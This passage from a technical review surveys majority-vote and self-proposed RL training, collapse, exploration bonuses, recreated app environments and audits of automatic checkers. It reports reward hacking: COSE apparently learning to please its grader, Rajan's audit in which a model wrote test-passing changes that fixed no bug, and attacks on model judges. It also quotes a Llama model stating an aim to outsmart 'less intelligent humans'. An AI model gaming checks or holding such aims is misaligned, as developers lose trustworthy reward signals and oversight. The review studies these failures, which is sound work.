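$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the share of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. The error $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update, and its relative size, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp \rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}} \rVert$, is the misdirection. If the gold update is ten steps north and the vote's update is nine steps north and two steps east, the shrinkage is 0.1 and the misdirection is 0.2. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes what the model learns.

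The formula for misdirection is

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong label. On one question, the sideways error has typical size $s_e$ and the gold gradient has typical size $s_g$. The average alignment between different questions is $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the gold gradients. An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

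The sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the number of questions, as in a random walk. The gold gradients share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. Suppose half the labels are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02.

| Questions per batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Misdirection, shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
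|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Larger batches almost eliminate the misdirection from unrelated errors. With shared errors, it never falls below $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.5 in this example.

The errors of real votes were nearly unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The average alignment between vote errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about the same as for completely random rewards.

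### Votes and gold reward on five models

Even two gold updates point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions in half and compared the gold update on one half with the gold and vote updates on the other. They measured agreement as the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 when the updates point the same way. The last column gives the agreement corrected for the limited number of questions, with a 95 percent interval.

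| Model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Vote and gold, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

For all five models, the vote pointed in the same direction as gold reward, within the margin of error. But the comparison covers only questions with both right and wrong solutions, which left 164 of the 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. When every solution to a question is wrong, gold reward produces no update, while the vote can still reinforce the most common mistake. The table may therefore overstate how well the vote works on the hardest questions.

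To test whether the pattern of reward errors matters separately from their number, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They flipped rewards at random in one condition, and in the other they flipped the same share using a single rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Agreement with gold, random flips | Agreement with gold, common rule |
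|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20 percent | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 percent | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards shrinks the expected update to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times its original size. With 30 percent of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40 percent as large but points in the same direction. Under the common rule, the same share of errors turned the update slightly away from the gold direction.

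Confidence rewards also have an error that is shared across questions, because they always favour confident solutions. On the same model, a self-certainty reward agreed with gold at 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that self-certainty collapsed even where voting helped.

Gold reward still produced the better model. After 20 updates, the vote had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for gold reward. When the trained models answered by a vote of 64 attempts, the gains were 2.6 points for the model trained on the vote and 9.9 for the one trained on gold reward. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap. Over nine successive updates, the vote errors had an average alignment of 0.03, so they built up slightly faster than a random walk would.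 The average alignment of the gold updates was 0.40.

The runs by Wilson and colleagues were also short, with 20 updates of 256 questions each, or 5,120 questions in total. The DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 400 to 600 updates of 16 questions each, or 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Wilson and colleagues may therefore have stopped before a collapse would have begun.

### Does agreement only sharpen existing answers?

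He et al. explain the eventual collapse differently. They argue that these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, making its most common answers more common whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the reward for each answer is the chance that another attempt agrees with it. The average reward is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. Subtracting this average gives the first answer an advantage of +0.12 and the others −0.08 and −0.18. Repeated updates drive the first answer towards 100 percent, even if the second answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round.

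Du, Huang and Li (2026) prove in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the vote's reward carries no more information about the true reward than the sampled answers do. This limits what the model can learn about a question from its own answers to it, but does not rule out learning from other questions.

Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that training on some questions improves a model's answers to others. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 updates on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately cannot explain these corrections. Only 4.4 percent of the majority answers that were right before training became wrong.

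Other results look much more like sharpening. Training on majority-vote answers produced about 90 percent of the gain from training on correct answers when models were scored on single attempts, but only about a quarter of the gain when they were scored on the majority vote of 64 attempts. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study that trained three models on test questions using majority-vote answers. Together, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and learned to solve 0.7 percent, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

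The two accounts are compatible because sharpening describes what the reward favours on one question, while the batch analysis describes what happens when all the questions change the same weights. Mistakes that differ from question to question mostly cancel, so the skills that the questions have in common can improve. Giving the same answer to every question is a shared mistake, so a larger batch would not cancel it. This would explain how early success turns into collapse, but testing it requires measuring how closely errors align while a model collapses, which Wilson and colleagues did not do.

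### When exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding exploration, meaning anything that keeps the policy's answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang worked out how strong this reward has to be to prevent collapse in a simplified model of training on one question.

Suppose there are $n$ possible answers, the reward is the chance of agreement, and exploration pulls the policy with strength $c$ towards giving all answers equally often. If $c$ is below $1/n$, the policy nearly always settles on the answer that was most common at the start. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, it always ends up giving every answer equally often. In between, the outcome depends on the starting point. With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28.

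Within the middle range, stopping the policy from committing to one answer takes the least strength early, before that answer becomes more common. If the answer starts at 20 percent and the others are equally common, a strength of 0.18 is enough. If it starts at 40 percent, the required strength is 0.27.

Another form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. Near collapse, $G-1$ of the $G$ solutions in a group give the leading answer, and one gives something else. Hwang and Hwang's bonus is worth $\log(G-1)$ more to the rare answer, while the vote is worth 1 to the leading answer. A bonus with coefficient $c_b$ therefore stops the leading answer from taking over when

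$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}.$$

For groups of eight, that is 0.51, assuming the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division enlarges the reward from the vote, so a bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as strong.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer on 66 to 79 percent of the problems they counted. Adding the bonus before the division, with a coefficient of 0.6, cut this to 2 percent or less, but adding it afterwards with the same coefficient had almost no effect.

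Compared with training without it, the bonus that prevented collapse raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts from 56 to 71 percent, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 48 to 37 percent. Single-attempt accuracy before training was 35 percent. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, its pick was right 57 percent of the time with the bonus, 53 percent without it and 60 percent for the untrained model, so a developer with a good way to choose among answers would have done better not to train by vote.

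Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their simplified model, exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change which answer is most common. Such exploration can keep the right answer available, but correcting a wrong majority requires information from elsewhere.

### A small share of human labels

Researchers can use human labels to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on the other exams.

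They also found two ways to delay collapse without gold labels. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, judged by how strongly the votes agreed, worked about as well as training on the full set with gold reward. Having the original model vote once and keeping its labels throughout was more stable than fresh voting and about as accurate. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model reproduce much less of the gold update than fresh labels do. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but teach the model less per update.

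Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used true labels during training itself. They first showed that wrong labels drive the collapse, since training stayed stable when they removed the questions on which the vote was wrong. They then asked which wrong labels a person should correct, and measured the value of a correction by how much it would change the advantages:

$$s_i = \lVert A_i - \tilde{A}_i \rVert_2,$$

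where $A_i$ lists the advantages of the solutions under the true label and $\tilde{A}_i$ lists them under the vote. In the example with 16 solutions, $s_i$ is 6.0. If none of the 16 had been right, it would be 4.0, because the true label would only cancel a bad update. If seven had given the wrong answer and six the right one, it would be 7.3. Labels are therefore most valuable where the right answer is a close runner-up.

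When Wang and colleagues labeled 20 percent of the problems, choosing them by this measure gave the largest gains. Training still collapsed when they chose problems at random or by how spread out the answers were. But calculating $s_i$ requires the true answer, which is unknown until the label is bought, so the researchers trained two small classifiers on the labels they already had. One predicts whether the vote is right, and the other predicts $s_i$ when the vote is probably wrong. The system keeps the votes that the first classifier predicts are right, buys labels for the most valuable of the other problems and drops the rest. With the same 20 percent budget, this method beat plain voting in mathematics and logic on several models and came much closer to gold reward.

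A program can sometimes replace these labels. Gupta and Joshi report that using a proof checker to test the majority answer matched gold reward on average across nine benchmarks. Voting had failed on a Llama model until Rahman and colleagues first trained the model on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this method still needs true answers, but earlier in the process.

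For supervision costs, the saving applies only to the part of each task's price that pays for its answer. If that part is $\ell$ and people label a share $q$ of the tasks, the earlier cost formula becomes

$$\text{human cost} \approx K\,[\,a + N\,(b - \ell + q\ell)\,] + \text{audits},$$

since no person judges individual rollouts. In the earlier $270,000 illustration, the 500 tasks cost $250,000. If half the price of a task paid for its answer, labelling only 20 percent of the tasks would cut the total to $170,000. The half is invented, and someone still has to write all 500 tasks and build the environment.

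A developer also needs some labels to notice a collapse, and a smaller training set does not need proportionally fewer of them. One percent of 500 tasks is five, too few to tell a fall in accuracy from chance, while 174 labelled tasks would be more than a third of the 500. This approach therefore saves the most labels for task types with many thousands of tasks and the fewest for a developer who adds many small task types. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked at about the same time on several mathematics exams, so closely related task types might be able to share a labelled set.

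## Experiments in which agents set their own tasks and a program checks them

The majority-vote experiments used questions written by people, but no answers. A model can write the questions too, but they may be ambiguous or impossible, and nobody knows the right answers in advance. The most reliable of these systems therefore give the model a program that can run a task and report the result.

### Absolute Zero

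*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter as the checker. One model both proposes and solves coding tasks. The tasks take three of the forms that Sancaktar and colleagues used: predicting a program's output (deduction), finding an input that produces a given output (abduction) and writing a program from examples (induction). In abduction, any input that produces the given output is correct. In induction, the program must also work on hidden examples.

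The proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output, so the proposer never has to supply the answer. For induction tasks, the proposer writes new inputs for an earlier program. The system rejects programs that crash, use a forbidden package or give different outputs when run twice. Each time, the proposer receives some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

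If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times. Favoring rarely solved tasks is fairly safe here because every valid task has a known solution, so a low success rate does not mean that the task is impossible.

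The table compares the results with those of models trained on tasks people had collected. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Collected tasks | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 in maths | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 in maths | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
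| Qwen2.5-7B | None, Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | No further training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 in coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 484,000 in maths and coding | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None, Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The paper's main claim is that its best model beat the previous best by 1.8 points overall, 50.4 to 48.6. But those two models started from different base models. When both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, the one that used 57,000 human-collected problems led by 1.8 points. Human mathematics data also gave the best mathematics scores. But practice on self-written coding puzzles helped about as much as training on 8,500 mathematics problems, which is impressive for a system that never practised mathematics directly.

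The proposer's reward contributed little to the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, a proposer that received instructions but no training still led to an overall score of 45.4, which preserved 80 percent of the full gain. Hiding earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the score to 43.8, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3. Task variety therefore seems to have mattered more than aiming at the right difficulty.

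The starting model mattered even more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2.

People supplied the three task forms, the instructions for both roles, the checks on programs, the list of forbidden packages and one example program, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without the example. While working on a task, the Llama model wrote of an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues say the system still needs human oversight.

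### Replacing the interpreter with a vote

An interpreter cannot check most questions written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's reward is highest when about half the answers agree, and it is reduced when the challenger repeats itself. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests.

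This reward tends to make the labels less reliable as the challenger improves, a problem that did not arise with the interpreter. When only half the answers agree, the question may be usefully hard, but it may also be badly worded, or the most common answer may be wrong.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning What to Practice* that training on such labels can reinforce errors from one round to the next, and that the solver's scores can level off or fall. Questions also grew longer without becoming more instructive, for instance when a story was added around the same calculation.

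The DiagEvo system makes two changes intended to prevent this. In the first, a separate model compares a solver's failed attempt with one that matched the majority, and describes where the reasoning first went wrong. For example, the solver might not have checked whether a value was allowed. The challenger then writes new questions around that mistake. It could not identify what to target from difficulty alone, because quite different questions can expose the same mistake.

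The second change is that DiagEvo keeps a question only if the leading answer has enough votes relative to the runner-up. If five of ten attempts give one answer and four give another, another ten attempts could easily reverse the result. If five attempts agree and the other five all give different answers, the leading answer is much more secure, even though it still has only half the votes.

The next table gives average scores over nine benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, including results for R-Few and DARC. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the challenger a few human-written examples. DARC uses outside documents and difficulty targets. The scores for Absolute Zero, R-Few and DARC come from DARC's developers, so small differences may reflect how each team ran its tests.

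| Method | Outside help during training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 50.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 53.8 |
| R-Few | Human-written examples | 55.1 |
| DARC | Documents and difficulty targets | 56.3 |
| DiagEvo | A 4-billion-parameter model that finds mistakes | 57.4 |

DiagEvo did best without any human-written tasks, but its diagnostic model, which looks for mistakes, had already been through instruction training, unlike the solver. Some of the gain may come from that training. A larger diagnostic model raised the average to 58.2. DiagEvo also treats a weakness as mastered when the solver's answers agree, so a solver that consistently makes the same mistake can pass.

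### Judging with confidence

A vote needs short answers that a program can compare. COSE, the system in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead has one model write questions, score their quality, answer them and score the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) similarly adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

COSE tries to limit the damage from bad judgements by trusting uncertain ones less. It measures confidence by how strongly the model favours particular tokens while writing a judgement. If $v$ is the quality score of the question, $c_V$ the confidence in that score and $c_J$ the confidence in the judgement of the answer, then the answer's weight in training is

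$$w = \text{clip}(v\,c_V\,c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1).$$

The paper gives the example of a 240-litre tank that fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks at 4. The solver leaves out the leak and answers 20 minutes instead of 30. The judge gives this answer 0.55 out of 1, with a confidence of only 0.31. The three factors multiply to 0.098, which is raised to the minimum weight of 0.1. A correct answer to another question, judged confidently, gets a weight of 0.67, but a wrong judgement made with the same confidence would also produce a weight of 0.67.

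COSE's reported gains are too large to believe. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 44 to 95 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 18 to 72 percent on trivia. Self-training gives a model no new source of facts, and Song and colleagues found that self-checking brought almost no gain on trivia. Another language model, gpt-4.1-nano, graded the answers, and the trained model probably learned to write answers that this grader accepts, whether or not they are right.

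The coding results are more credible because a program ran the tests. These are the percentages of coding problems solved.

| Model | Before training | COSE without confidence weights | COSE | Absolute Zero's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1 | 45.1 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.0 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

Training Llama on unweighted judgements lowered its score by almost 4 points. Weighting the judgements by confidence recovered the loss but added little more. Using the interpreter helped Llama more than the weights did, but it hardly helped the smaller Qwen model. Confidence weights therefore seem useful for preventing a loss, which is a much more modest result than the paper's headline figures suggest.

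### Websites with a database to query

The systems above answer self-contained questions, but agents also need an environment to act in. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions that a proposer writes, points out that earlier self-play methods often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used GPT-5.2 to copy 149 real websites from screenshots. Each copy has working pages, a database and a set of commands for querying it. GPT-5.2 then wrote about 50 tasks per site, each with a program that checks the result. In one task, the agent must sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio by price and report the cheapest. The program looks up the right answer in the database, so no model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

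Copying a site and writing its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. At the prices in the earlier illustration, one replica and 50 tasks would cost $45,000. Four graduate students inspected 30 cases and found that 90 percent of the tasks could be done as described, but only 76 percent of the checking programs judged completion correctly. The most common cause of wrong judgments was that resetting a site filled its database with different data, which made the stored answer wrong. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the checking programs can catch this. With only 30 cases, the true error rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

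They trained two small models on successful attempts from 97 of the sites and tested them on different websites. Qwen3-4B completed 13.9 percent of tasks, up from 7.9 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 9.1 points. Results also improved with more training sites. These are real gains from very cheap environments, but a much stronger model, rather than the models being trained, proposed the tasks and built the sites.

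### Trace2World

A copied website can work perfectly and still behave differently from the original. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app in which tapping "disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen. A copy built with an earlier method changed the setting immediately. The copy passed a check of the final setting, so an agent could earn full reward in it for behaviour that would fail in the real app.

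The system starts from 1,570 recordings of people successfully using 50 real apps. A model combines all the recordings of an app into one description of its pages, data and the effect of each action, leaving out anything it cannot determine from the recordings. A model writes the code for a copy of the app only after this description is finished. The system then replays every recorded task in the copy and repairs the code wherever the copy behaves differently from the recording, but it may not change the description to make a test pass.

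The copies fully reproduced 91.1 percent of 200 recorded tasks, compared with 59.8 percent for the best earlier method. The figure fell to 79.1 percent when the researchers validated the copies without the recordings.

Agents trained in the two kinds of copy improved by similar amounts in simulation, 16.7 points with the recordings and 17.7 without. On the same 100 tasks on real phones, the gains were 15.7 points with the recordings and 9.7 without, so a developer who looked only at the simulator results would have chosen the worse environments.

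Wang, Zhou and colleagues then tested whether new tasks should be based on what the agent finds difficult. They trained an agent on 1,280 tasks, then continued training it in several ways for the same number of iterations. In the learner-guided version, a generator created new tasks that targeted the agent's weaknesses. A stronger model confirmed that each task was solvable, and the agent tried it four times to show whether its scores varied. The static version used the same generator without feedback from the agent.

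| Tasks used for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 48.7 |
| The original tasks again | 52.2 |
| The original tasks with different items or names | 55.3 |
| New tasks, static | 56.9 |
| New tasks, learner-guided | 61.1 |

About 76 percent of the learner-guided tasks produced varied scores, compared with 46 percent of the static ones. This difference explains the 4-point advantage well, because an agent learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. Training on more of the valid tasks, with less selection, reached only 57.8 percent.

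However, the agent did not learn new rules from the new tasks, which, in the paper's words, "expand implementation, not semantics." For example, a recording of someone buying one kind of coffee can become a task to buy a latte, or to compare two drinks and buy the cheaper one. The generator may add the latte to the app's data and build a page for it if necessary, but buying still works as it did in the recording.

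This is partly a result of the design, since the system rejects any task that needs behaviour absent from the recordings, as it did with 167 of 1,152 proposals. Agents also found routes that no person had recorded. Of the 611 attempts that reached an endpoint by these routes, 486 used behaviour equivalent to something in the recordings. The system left out the other 125, which were ambiguous, invalid or unresolved. Some of those may have been legitimate ways to use the real app, but nobody had supplied the evidence to confirm it.

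### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes two different ways of training the agent, and only the second is self-improvement.

In the main training, the agent learned first from recordings of people playing, which made up most of its data, and then through reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, contractors started at random points in the games, looked around and suggested tasks. The team added tasks from the recordings and dropped any that a person could not finish in time. Programs checked the results, some by looking for text on the screen, and people had to write these checks by hand.

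The self-improvement experiments used ASKA, a Viking survival game excluded from this training. A Gemini model watched videos of the agent's attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted the model's scoring instructions to agree with human preferences.

In the first experiment, people wrote a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. But the scores came from the same Gemini model that had supplied the training rewards. The agent may have learned partly how to get high scores from that model, so its higher average is weak evidence that it had become better than the players.

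In the second experiment, another Gemini model also chose the tasks, with instructions to focus on skills needed to progress in the game. The trained agent then followed the team's step-by-step instructions and built a shelter within an hour, well beyond what the original agent had managed. This is better evidence because the game determines whether a shelter exists, but it is only one demonstration in one game.

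The team also tried the method in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes. Practice in city scenes improved scores on most tasks in natural scenes, again according to the Gemini scorer. With generated scenes, people don't have to build each environment, though most of the tasks only involved finding and reaching something.

### Who supplied what

| System | Tasks | Environment | Verifier |
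|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model being trained, within three human-defined forms | Python, with human-set limits | Python |
| R-Zero | A copy of the starting model | None beyond text | Vote among the solver's answers |
| COSE | The model being trained | None beyond text | The same model |
| Recreated websites | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, copying sites that people built | Programs written by GPT-5.2 |
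| Trace2World | Human recordings, then a generator | Models, working from human recordings | Automatic success checks; recordings to validate the apps |
| SIMA 2, main training | Mostly contractors | Games and research simulators | Developers' checking programs |
| SIMA 2, self-improvement | People, then Gemini | A commercial game, then Genie 3 | Gemini, adjusted to human preferences |

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and COSE trained models without human data only in the sense that people wrote no individual tasks or answers for the reinforcement learning stage. The models had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code, and how much they could teach themselves depended on it. In *Absolute Zero*, for example, the Coder model started 3.6 points behind the ordinary Qwen model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

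SIMA 2 depends on human data even more clearly. Without gameplay training, its base Gemini model completed 3.2 percent of tasks in the training games. Self-improvement in ASKA began only after the agent had learned how to play from people's recordings.

Automating the tasks still saves a lot of money. In the earlier illustration, each task type cost $270,000, of which $250,000 went to 500 tasks. If a model can propose all 500 and a program can check them, the developer pays $20,000 for the environment, plus audits. But someone must still provide an environment and a trustworthy verifier for every new task type. If the model builds those too, as GPT-5.2 did for the websites, more of the remaining cost goes to finding its mistakes.

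### Tasks that never get proposed

Self-proposed training also leaves gaps that a better proposer's reward will not fill. Suppose a system uses GRPO with $G$ attempts per task. For a given kind of task, let $q$ be the chance that the proposer suggests it, $p$ the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $v$ the chance that the system can check it. The chance that a proposal leads to useful practice on that kind of task is then roughly

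$$q\,v\,\bigl[1 - p^G - (1-p)^G\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the chance of at least one success and at least one failure. With eight attempts, it is 99 percent when $p$ is 0.5 and about 8 percent when $p$ is 0.01. If any of the three factors is zero, the agent gets no practice, however long training continues.

Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time, because random ones would be harder to check. The model therefore gets no practice at writing simulations with random events. Absolute Zero also forbids certain packages, including a common one for copying and moving files, so the model gets no practice with those either. A proposer that suggested such programs would lose reward and learn to suggest them less.

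When an agent files an expense report, a program can check whether the total is right and a receipt is attached, but it cannot easily check whether a $300 client dinner was a reasonable use of money. A task proposer that is rewarded only for checkable tasks will produce many variations on totals and receipts. The agent's scores will rise, but it will get no practice in judging whether an expense is reasonable. Yang and colleagues write that generated tasks cannot support learning unless something can evaluate their outcomes.

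A reward also cannot reinforce a task that the model never proposes. Instructions to vary the tasks help, but they mostly produce variations on what the model has already learned and what the environment allows. SIMA 2's task setter focused on crafting and building because people told it that progress in the game mattered.

An agent may still improve at work it has not practised. Training on Absolute Zero's coding tasks also improved performance in mathematics, and Trace2World's agent rose from 26.0 to 50.7 percent on tasks that required moving between two apps, although every training task used only one. It also gained 13.6 points in apps left out of its training, compared with 21.6 in the apps it had practised on. But all these tests had outcomes that somebody could define and check, so they give little reason to expect the expense agent to learn to question the dinner. A training score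 that covers only totals and receipts does not measure whether it has.

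## Audits of automatic checkers

A program that checks totals and receipts can be wrong. In the recreated websites, about a quarter of the inspected checking programs misjudged whether the agent had completed the task. These errors included both false positives and false negatives. A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong results it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right results it rejects.

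Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies gives the widest view of these errors. They searched three online databases for work published up to September 2026, followed the reference lists of four key papers, and read the promising candidates in full. They searched only in English and may have missed work that uses other terms. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None trained agents on long tasks with a faulty checker. The studies' methods also differ too much to compare the sizes of their effects, so the review compares only the directions.

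### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes the notation and compares it with a reference. If the reference is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a simple text comparison rejects a correct answer.

Most errors are rejections of right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on the output of a strong open model. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but on one difficult dataset they accepted only 78 percent of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept only 35 to 58 percent of right answers to general science questions.

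Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives without human judges by rewriting reference answers in ways that provably kept their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Models may rarely write some of these variants, so a checker that accepts 53.8 percent of them will not necessarily reject nearly half of the correct answers in training.

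Answer checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention one that accepts whole numbers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error.

### Test suites

Tests run a program only on the inputs that somebody thought to include, so a wrong program can pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a set of simple Python problems with about three tests each, for which other researchers had generated about 105 extra tests per problem. During training, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang confirmed that about 48 percent of these programs were wrong, which suggests that the extra tests often reject correct programs.

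*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) searched for wrong solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes. A language model tried to write changes that passed the tests without fixing the bug, and a program compared their behaviour with that of the programmer's original fix. An older model found a passing change that behaved differently from the original fix on 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent. (Gupta and Joshi give 28.5 percent, from an earlier version of the paper.) A newer model did so on 57.8 percent of the tasks, or 32 percent when it could not see part of the original fix.

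These figures count tasks with at least one suspect solution, so they are not false-positive rates. A change can also behave differently from the original fix and still be acceptable. The newer model's figure falls from 57.8 to 21.8 percent when the count includes only differences on cases that the bug report described.

Ordinary training data contains fewer errors. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, all from the data used to train an open coding agent. One model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of them to be wrong fixes, and including those flagged only by a second reviewer raises the share to 10.5 percent. No person checked these verdicts.

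A model can write additional tests, but these tend to reject correct programs. In Rajan's trial, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9 percent) failed on the original fix. A developer can filter out such tests automatically by running them on a fix known to be correct, but the remaining tests may still miss the wrong solution. In the runs that used this filter, another model judged whether the tests caught the wrong solution, and only 26 of the 42 favourable verdicts that Rajan could check were right.

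### Model judges

A language model can judge answers that no rule can compare, but it tends to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report a study of 500 mathematics problems in which a model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones.

At those rates, if a policy got half of 1,000 questions right, the model judge would accept 419 right answers and 168 wrong ones, so about 29 percent of the answers it rewarded would be wrong. Deliberate attacks can raise a judge's false-positive rate further, to more than 80 percent on average for one well-known open model. One trained reward model was stricter, accepting only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejecting 39 percent of right ones.

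Developers might try to fix this by letting several judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

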